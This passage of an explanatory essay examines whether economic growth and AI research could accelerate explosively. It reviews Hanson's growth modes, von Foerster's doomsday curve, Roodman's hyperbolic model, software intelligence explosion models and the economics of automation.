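Hanson attributed the gap between a doubling time of 6.3 years and the observed 15 to a slow transition to industry that was still under way. In his preferred fit, the old and new modes carry equal weight in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then. World output doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing only about 3.7% a year. The 6.3-year mode has not appeared, so the better version of the forecast is three weeks to three months.

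Even that range depends on how one counts transitions. Hanson also fitted a simpler sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%). This version splits the Industrial Revolution into two steps, a 15-fold speed-up to a 58-year doubling time and then a fourfold speed-up to 15 years. If the next jump resembles one of those steps, the economy will double every one to four years. A four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling every three weeks.

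The timing is even less certain. By 2008, the industrial economy had already doubled more times than the farming economy ever did, so by that comparison the next transition was overdue. Hanson got a date around 2075 by comparing industry with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. He wrote in the abstract of a later version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

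In an earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had reached a much later date by analyzing growth in terms of the supply and demand for investment. In today's slow-growth economy, people's impatience limits how much they invest, and better technology mostly raises the share of income they save. Once they save nearly everything worth saving, better technology raises the rate of return instead, and growth can become very fast. By his estimates, an adjusted savings rate rose from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continues, the rate will approach 100% around 2150.

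Hanson doubted that any single technology could bring the change sooner. To do so, a technology would have to improve even the worst project that investors still fund, and therefore almost every kind of investment. Free electricity generation, for example, would change little at first, because most of the price of electricity covers delivery. Yet in June 1998, the month this essay appeared, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that counting growth modes suggested a transition within about 50 years. This was a century earlier than the essay's method had suggested, though both methods used much the same history.

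By 2008 he had identified machines that could do most human work as a candidate for a technology broad enough to matter. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so such machines would affect nearly everything. This reasoning comes from economics, though, and the growth record cannot show whether anyone will build them.

### The curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over nearly 2,000 years. Their equation puts the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by this equation, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

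The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had an error of five and a half years either way. The curve matched population growth well for three decades. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found that the population was ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the end date.

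The population then quickly fell below the curve. The equation gives 8.3 billion people in 2004 and about 200 billion at the start of 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion and reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. According to Cohen, the two diverged because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

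Von Foerster may have been less surprised than his critics when the forecast failed. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he wanted people to control population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. If the forecast was meant to change people's behavior, it isn't refuted by their having done so. But the episode still shows the risk of extrapolation. The curve fitted nearly 2,000 years of history and most of the next 35 years, then failed because people began to behave differently.

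### Why growth might feed on itself

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better ideas about farming produce more food, and in a world near subsistence, more food leads to more people. If the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population keeps up with technology, then the percentage growth rate of population is also proportional to its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years, and unlike von Foerster, he included a correction for the recent slowdown.

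David Roodman extended the approach to economic output in a 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit of technology and one unit of all other inputs, such as workers and factories, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, investment doubles both. Doubling the workers and factories doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the second generation each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the third generation, output reaches 1,764.

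Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assumption. In the economist Robert Solow's version, technology improves at a fixed rate however much a society spends on research. This produces steady growth, which matches the last century in rich countries, but doesn't explain where new technology comes from. Roodman found that when a society can invest its output in every input, including technology, the model economy tends either to explode or to decay. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

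He then fitted a model with one variable, gross world product, to estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model includes random shocks to allow for events such as the Black Death, and he ran it thousands of times to see how history might have gone. He hoped that the randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from 2019, half the simulated paths reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The estimated chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10^69. That probability depends on the equation, which cannot represent a lasting change in how growth works, so it doesn't show that a Singularity is inevitable.

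Roodman also tested the model by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data and comparing its predictions with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than a smooth curve allows. Output at the four most recent data points, all since 1990, was low relative to the simulations. Without random shocks, the model implies growth of about 6% in 2019 and 9% in 2026, but the world economy has been growing at around 3%.

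Hanson had also fitted a hyperbola to his own output series. It fitted much worse than his growth modes, with an average error of 10%, and reached infinity in 2004. His models had some advantage because they have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three. But three hyperbolas fitted to long-run data have given end dates of 2004, 2026 and 2047, and two of those dates have passed.

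### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the Singularity in the 2000s, expected accelerating technology to appear in ordinary growth statistics much sooner. In a 2001 essay he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared this with the record from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, when the housing bubble was getting under way, and in 2021, when the economy rebounded from the pandemic.

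When FAI published its analysis in January, growth had also exceeded 3.5% in most quarters of the second Trump administration. But FAI calculated that even 5.1% growth in a quarter would fall within the normal range, while 10% would be real evidence of a change.

Kurzweil acknowledged the problem in 2024 and argued that GDP misses most of the value of information technology. A smartphone is far more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. He estimated that social media gave American users benefits worth over $1 trillion in 2019 but added about $36 billion in advertising revenue to GDP.

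The argument has some merit, but the amounts look too small. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019. If the whole $1 trillion had appeared over the previous 15 years, counting it would raise annual growth from roughly 2% to 2.3%. Growth would reach 3.5% only if uncounted services were worth around $5 trillion a year. FAI also suggests a simpler explanation, that people value each further gain in computing power less than the last.

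### How much can the past tell us?

The early data are poor. Researchers infer world output in 5000 BCE from population estimates that are partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are among the most widely used, jokingly admitted that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Hanson's case for steady growth among foragers rests partly on genetic studies that "cannot reject" it, which is weak support.

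Better numbers might not change the forecast much, however. If there were 100,000 early humans instead of 10,000, the foraging economy doubled about every 375,000 years and farming sped up growth 400-fold. A similar jump today would still mean doubling in about two weeks. The bigger problem is that two estimates far apart in time cannot show whether growth between them was steady. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky describes growth in the farming era as "perhaps pretty chaotic", in which case an average doubling time is a poor guide to how the economy behaved.

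Two transitions are also a very small sample. Hanson tested his method by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The four-exponential version predicted that output would rise 35-fold, impressively close to the actual 37-fold rise, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. But industry was well established by 1900, so this tested whether the models could follow a transition already under way. A harder test would be to apply the method in 1700, when the only precedent was the 250-fold speed-up that farming brought. Dividing farming's doubling time of 900 years by 250 would have given a new doubling time of 3.6 years. This would have correctly suggested that dramatic change was possible, but overestimated its speed by a factor of four.

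The slowdown in population growth is a more direct objection to the hyperbolic view, because it breaks the feedback that produced the curve. Extra output used to support more people, who came up with more ideas, but richer societies now have fewer children. According to Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Growth in the United States has not shown that acceleration. Output per person there has risen by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. On Roodman's curve, the growth rate of world output should have risen about sixfold between 1870 and 2019. World growth did rise, but part of the increase came from poorer countries adopting existing technology, and they can only catch up once. The American record matters more here because the country has been at or near the technological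 frontier for most of that time. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* argues that we should expect at least exponential growth, since many technologies have sustained it for long periods.

Hanson's view fits this evidence better than the hyperbola does. Growth should be steady within a growth mode, as it has been for a century and a half, so this steadiness is little evidence about whether another mode will follow. That also makes his view hard to test, because almost any amount of steady growth is compatible with a later jump.

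Defenders of the hyperbola reply that earlier slowdowns ended too, and that AI could restore the broken feedback. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth prevented the Singularity that von Foerster's equation predicted, but that AI may revive it because money could buy AI researchers. Tom Davidson makes a similar case in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy), based partly on growth models that predict an explosion once machines can replace workers. Davidson adds that nobody fully understands why growth sped up over the long run or why it has been roughly constant since 1900, so ruling out another acceleration would be overconfident.

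These replies seem right to put some probability on much faster growth. They also shift the argument from history to AI, because a feedback loop that worked through births is weak evidence of how well one would work through computer chips. If AI can't do most of the work of researchers, the low birth rates that pulled population below von Foerster's curve will also keep economic output below Roodman's.

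## Could AI research feed on itself fast enough to explode?

The feedback loop that once sped up growth depended on births, so it was slow because children take years to grow up. AI could create a much shorter loop if software can do AI research, since better software would mean more research. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement added more research effort than the next one required.

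### An equation for new ideas

Most models of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed of progress, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the speed, because teams often unknowingly pursue the same idea and large groups spend more time coordinating. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for this. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

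The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is the difficulty Bostrom raised about Good's argument. For example, AI labs have already removed duplicated text from their training data and cannot gain from doing it again. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

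With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. Jones argues that growth has been steady in practice because the number of researchers has grown too. If that number grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles the efficiency of AI software, and 2 if doubling the input quadruples the efficiency.

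### When software does the research

Suppose AI can do everything that a human AI researcher does. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does on a given chip, and let C be the number of chips. The AI workforce is then C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

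If the stock of chips is fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Making software more efficient adds researchers, which raises the speed through λ, but also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the speed through β. The growth rate keeps rising if p is greater than 1, which means that λ is greater than β, or equivalently that r is greater than 1.

Small differences in p have enormous effects. Suppose A starts at 1 and dA/dt = 0.5 × A^p, with time in years.

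| Years | A if p = 0.8 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before when p is 1.2, and about 15% more when p is 0.8. After two years, the three cases would be very hard to tell apart with real measurements. Even the slowest case gives a 32-fold improvement in a decade, so AI could still progress very fast without an explosion.

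*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* shows how strongly the outcome depends on β. In its basic model, p is 2, the value Jones's equation gives if researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find. AI capability in this model becomes infinite about 2.2 years after AI matches its human engineers.

The version with chips is limited in a different way because, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it describes more and more AI researchers of the same intelligence. Ord says "labor explosion" would be a better name. He considers this version something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more useful.

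### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI fully automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research inputs across different areas of AI, and estimated that efficiency doubles between one and four times for each doubling of inputs (r between 1 and 4). If that is right, a software intelligence explosion is close to the default outcome once AI can do all the research.

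Other estimates are less one-sided. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, collects them in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central values are 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language-model estimate, by Ho and Whitfill, has a range that stays above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). I would give that estimate more weight than the one for chess, because language models are the closest of these to what the leading labs build. But all of this evidence comes from years when labs were adding both researchers and chips, so it is hard to know how much progress the researchers would have made with the chips they already had.

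### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli also objects to the standard equation. It multiplies chips by efficiency, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, and so does assuming that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a much better one.

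Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a chip produces on those tasks. The model holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed. Under these assumptions, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and being very good at one does not make up for falling short on the other.

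If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the remaining tasks. The tightness of this bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks raises total research at most about sixfold. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 370-fold. If tasks could not make up for each other at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

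If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the supply of chips limits research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. As AI learns to do more tasks, the lab has to spread the same chips over all of them, and its total research can never exceed the work of 2,000 people. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, just as births increased the number of people in the older feedback loop.

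Tadepalli tests the two conditions by calculating a separate return for each, which must be above 1 for the condition to hold. Judging from the pooled data, efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold. That puts the return for efficiency at 1.07, so doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. It needs to be at least twice as efficient to sustain the next doubling.

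Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the data Tadepalli uses, time horizons had doubled about every four months since 2023, and each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this progress to software and the rest to more computing power, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

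| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The last two columns come from 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs within the ranges found in published research. AI research explodes in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is only the share of simulations, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability of an explosion. Different input ranges would have given a different percentage.

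The estimate of capability returns looks comfortably high, but the evidence for it is thin. The 60% depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, and Tadepalli estimated that share from only 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI research tasks, so the 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy. Setting it to zero would cut the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35.

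Efficiency is still the bigger uncertainty. Knowing its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, more than knowing all the other inputs would. Explosions occur in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

The four measurements behind the efficiency estimate differ widely. Three imply improvements of roughly 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year. For the fourth, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old AI designs with and without individual innovations, and found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits depend on the size of the model. The remaining improvement was about 9% a year. Used alone, this figure would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

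Tadepalli gives this measurement one-sixth of the weight. It may deserve more, because a software intelligence explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so labs could not keep getting extra value from old innovations by training ever larger models. But the measurement that gets half the weight is the only one based on the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a lab can run.

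The model also leaves out some ways for an explosion to happen. In the model, AI never automates every research task, although some forecasters expect it to do so within a few years. And if AI became much better than people at choosing which experiments to run, this would appear in the model only as higher efficiency on one task.

### Chips for experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers, but labs also need chips to test ideas and train new models. This omission weakens the case for an explosion more than any other in the model, because a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

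A rough correction using the paper's own figures lowers the main estimate of the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Using a calculation by Ho and Whitfill, Tadepalli estimates that research inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year if they include chips for experiments, compared with 2.4-fold for staff alone. The estimated returns fall because labs used more inputs to get the same efficiency gains. Tadepalli includes this possibility in the simulations, but only as the extreme end of a range.

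Whether AI research could feed on itself fast enough to explode depends partly on how well extra research labor can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion requires an elasticity of substitution between research labor and chips above 1, and also requires AI to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing unless the lab also gets more chips.

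They estimate the elasticity in two ways and get opposite answers. When they count all the chips used for research, it is 2.58, so labor replaces chips quite easily. When they count experiments at the scale of the largest models, it is about zero, so labor cannot replace chips at all. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether tests on small models reliably predict what will work on large ones. If they do, AI researchers could run huge numbers of these tests with few chips. If they don't, researchers need more chips, which a software intelligence explosion by definition does not provide.

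The stock of chips would eventually grow. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the software loop from two others, in which AI helps people design better chips or produce more of them. These could keep progress accelerating if the software loop alone could not.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several such loops. Advances in one research field help others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other research sectors produces a finite-time singularity within six years. The software loop therefore need not be strong enough to produce a singularity by itself. But this result assumes that the loops work together smoothly, and the loops outside software involve factories and physical equipment,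 which take much longer to improve than code.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that AI improves continuously. In practice, a lab uses each AI system to help build the next, and gets a better researcher only when the new system is finished. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

Two hypothetical labs each start with an AI whose capability is 2. At the first lab, every generation takes six months, and each new system's capability is the square of the last one's. At the second lab, each generation adds only 1 to capability. Its first generation also takes six months, but each later one takes half as long as the one before.

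| Generation | First lab: month | First lab: capability | Second lab: month | Second lab: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 4.3 billion | 11.63 | 7 |

The first lab makes very rapid progress, but its capability is finite at any date because it has completed only a finite number of generations by then. The second lab fits infinitely many generations into its first 12 months, so its capability goes to infinity even though every step is tiny.

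Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires both of the second lab's features. Capability must grow without limit, and generation times must approach zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Generation times of 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on approach zero too slowly, so their total grows without limit.

This is very hard to achieve physically. The second lab would have to complete its twentieth generation in about 30 seconds. Some kinds of improvement are that quick, such as an AI rewriting the software tools it uses, but Ord expects those gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops, but each probably has a minimum length.

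If so, an intelligence explosion could still be faster than exponential, as the first lab's is, without reaching infinity at any date. Some continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A × log A, also allow this. Jones's equation, which uses powers of A, rules it out because any p above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity. Tadepalli's model also rules it out, since every software intelligence explosion in it reaches infinity. Adding a minimum generation time would remove the infinity but could leave the acceleration.

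Rising growth rates alone therefore don't show that a finite-time singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure will still never reach infinity in finite time.

Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves at a steady exponential rate. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles at a new, much faster exponential rate. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling.

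That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Progress could stop because silicon chips or neural networks reach their own limits, or because AI lacks the training data to learn some skills. Two explosions that started from different technologies might therefore end at quite different levels.

Even if a measure of AI ability really did go to infinity, the AI's ability might still be limited. For example, the average time between an AI's mistakes on a certain kind of task becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. METR's time horizons have a similar problem. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but might still be worse than people at something METR does not test.

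Fast AI progress could still be dangerous even without an explosion. If automation made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of AI progress. Governments and safety researchers would have very little time to respond.

### How predictable would the date be?

The equations give one exact date for a finite-time singularity, but real breakthroughs come at irregular intervals. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modified the standard model so that improvements arrive at random times, and more often as AI gets better.

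They illustrate it with the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make p equal to 1.39. The value of λ is surprising, because anything above 1 means additional researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, p would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. This test is a little unfair, since the data reveal the ratio of the two numbers more clearly than either number alone, but it shows how close the estimates are to the threshold.

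With Chan and colleagues' values and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, take about 17 months, and infinitely many take 19 months. Randomness turns this into a range of dates whose width depends on the size of a typical improvement.

| Each improvement | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Chance within a year |
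|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost 0 |
| Adds 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles capability | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

The date of an explosion depends more on luck when progress comes from a few large improvements than when it comes from many small ones, whose random variations average out. Most of the luck comes early, because the later steps take so little time that a delay in them hardly matters. Randomness affects only the date, because in the model an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less, whatever the size of the improvements.

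Uncertainty about r therefore matters more than uncertainty about when the next breakthrough will come. Li and colleagues fit an illustrative distribution to a published estimate that r is between 0.73 and 2.09. Under that distribution, there is a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to explosion is about 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r barely above 1, at which progress takes years to accelerate noticeably.

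All of these dates depend on the assumption that an improvement starts helping with research immediately. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay before each improvement is used, there is no finite-time singularity for any value of r, which agrees with Ord's result. Capability can still grow very fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' estimates, it would eventually square about every six and a half months. An AI that had become 100 times as capable would be 10,000 times as capable after one period and 100 million times after two.

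In this model, assigning a fixed share of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety, only postpones the explosion. To slow growth to a steady exponential rate, a lab would have to divert 47% of its AI researchers by the time its AI was ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable. That would be a large sacrifice for a lab in a close race.

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady growth. They assume the easiest case, in which the observer sees every improvement when it happens and knows both how quickly improvements used to arrive and how strongly they would speed up in an explosion. If each improvement adds 1% to capability, the observer needs 130 improvements to limit the chance of error to 5%. This takes between six and seven months on average and leaves about ten months before the explosion.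 If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine, which takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months.

People outside the labs would find this much harder to judge, since they see only occasional model releases and noisy benchmark scores. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A sharp fall in those times would be evidence that the loop was speeding up, but if they stopped falling at several weeks or months, a finite-time singularity would look less likely.

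## Would faster AI progress transform the whole economy?

An AI lab's software could improve faster every month while most people's incomes grew no faster than before. Growth in the wider economy depends on how much ordinary work machines can take over and how much the remaining human work slows everything else. Economists who have modeled both factors disagree about when explosive growth would begin, with estimates ranging from a few years from now to never.

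### Machines that help workers, then replace them

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modeled an economy in which machines first make workers more valuable and later compete with them. Total output Y is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents set how much each input matters. Hanson chose 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years.

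At first, a machine that could do a person's job costs more than hiring the person, so businesses use computers only alongside workers. As computers get cheaper, workers produce more and wages rise with output per person. The economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, roughly the rate Hanson considered normal.

Once a machine costs less than the worker it replaces, firms can buy labor the way they buy computers, and labor's exponent of 0.25 moves to an input whose price halves every two years. Growth jumps to 45% a year, which doubles the economy every 18 months. Wages have to match the cost of a machine that does the same job, so they also halve every two years and might fall below what a person needs to live. People could still get much richer, but only if they owned some of the capital.

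Hanson considered these numbers conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. In a variant where producers learn from experience, cutting labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates indefinitely.

If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months. The effect is surprisingly mild because the equation multiplies its inputs together, which makes the elasticity of substitution between them exactly 1. Enough of one input can then always make up for a shortage of another, so a fixed number of human waiters never stops the economy from growing as long as the number of machines keeps increasing.

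### Weak links

Other economists think shortages matter more. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calibrated models of AI-driven growth use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential, so a task that people do slowly is a weak link that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

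Suppose output requires equal parts of design and construction, and the elasticity is 0.5. If AI produces ten times as much design, total output rises by 82%. A hundred times as much design raises it by 98%, and an unlimited amount only doubles it, because construction still limits output. With Hanson's elasticity of 1, a hundred times as much design would raise output tenfold.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They divided production and research into tasks and let machines gradually take over more of them. Explosive growth is possible in their framework if machines eventually do every task in both. Until then, the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth, according to the summary of the paper in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

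A simple formula shows how tight the limit is. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if some set of tasks became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of output, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If σ is one half, the outer exponent is 1, and unlimited free software multiplies output by 1/(1 − 0.02), a gain of about 2%. If half the economy became free and unlimited, output would double. The table gives the multiple for other cases. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, while Epoch AI's GATE model of automation uses 0.61 and allows values up to 0.83.

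| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all pay) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 108 | 8,000 |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. The choice of elasticity hardly matters for software alone, but for 95% of the economy it makes the difference between a society a few times richer than ours and one thousands of times richer.

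The 2% covers only the tasks that software already does. If AI programmers wrote software that took over bookkeeping or planned delivery routes, the affected share of output would grow and the economy would move to a lower row of the table. The calculation also leaves out any inventions that free software might lead to.

The evidence for an elasticity below 1 is reasonably good. A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere, yet their share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought enough more of it to raise its share. Studies of how easily equipment replaces workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates also include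 the effect of machines moving into new tasks. But this is an inference from past machines, and nobody has measured the elasticity for AI.

### How much growth has come from automation?

To find out what automation has contributed so far, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over and when. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The automation rate, which is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, averaged 1.7%.

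A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing at first. It gains later because the machine keeps improving while the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Because capital earned 35% of business income on average, this difference added about 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is growth in output beyond what extra workers and equipment explain. All other factors combined reduced productivity growth slightly, bringing the total to the 1.2% a year actually observed.

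They then imagined that machines had kept improving at the same pace since 1950 but had never taken over a new task. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The economy would still have needed elevator operators and typists, while the machines of 1950 would have become extremely cheap and their share of income would have dropped to almost nothing.

If this is right, AI adds little to growth by getting better at things computers already do. An intelligence explosion would transform the economy mainly by letting machines quickly take over work that people still do.

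The 87% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have shrunk without automation. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. They call the March 2026 draft preliminary. A month earlier, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave at Princeton, put the share of past growth due to automation at "around half".

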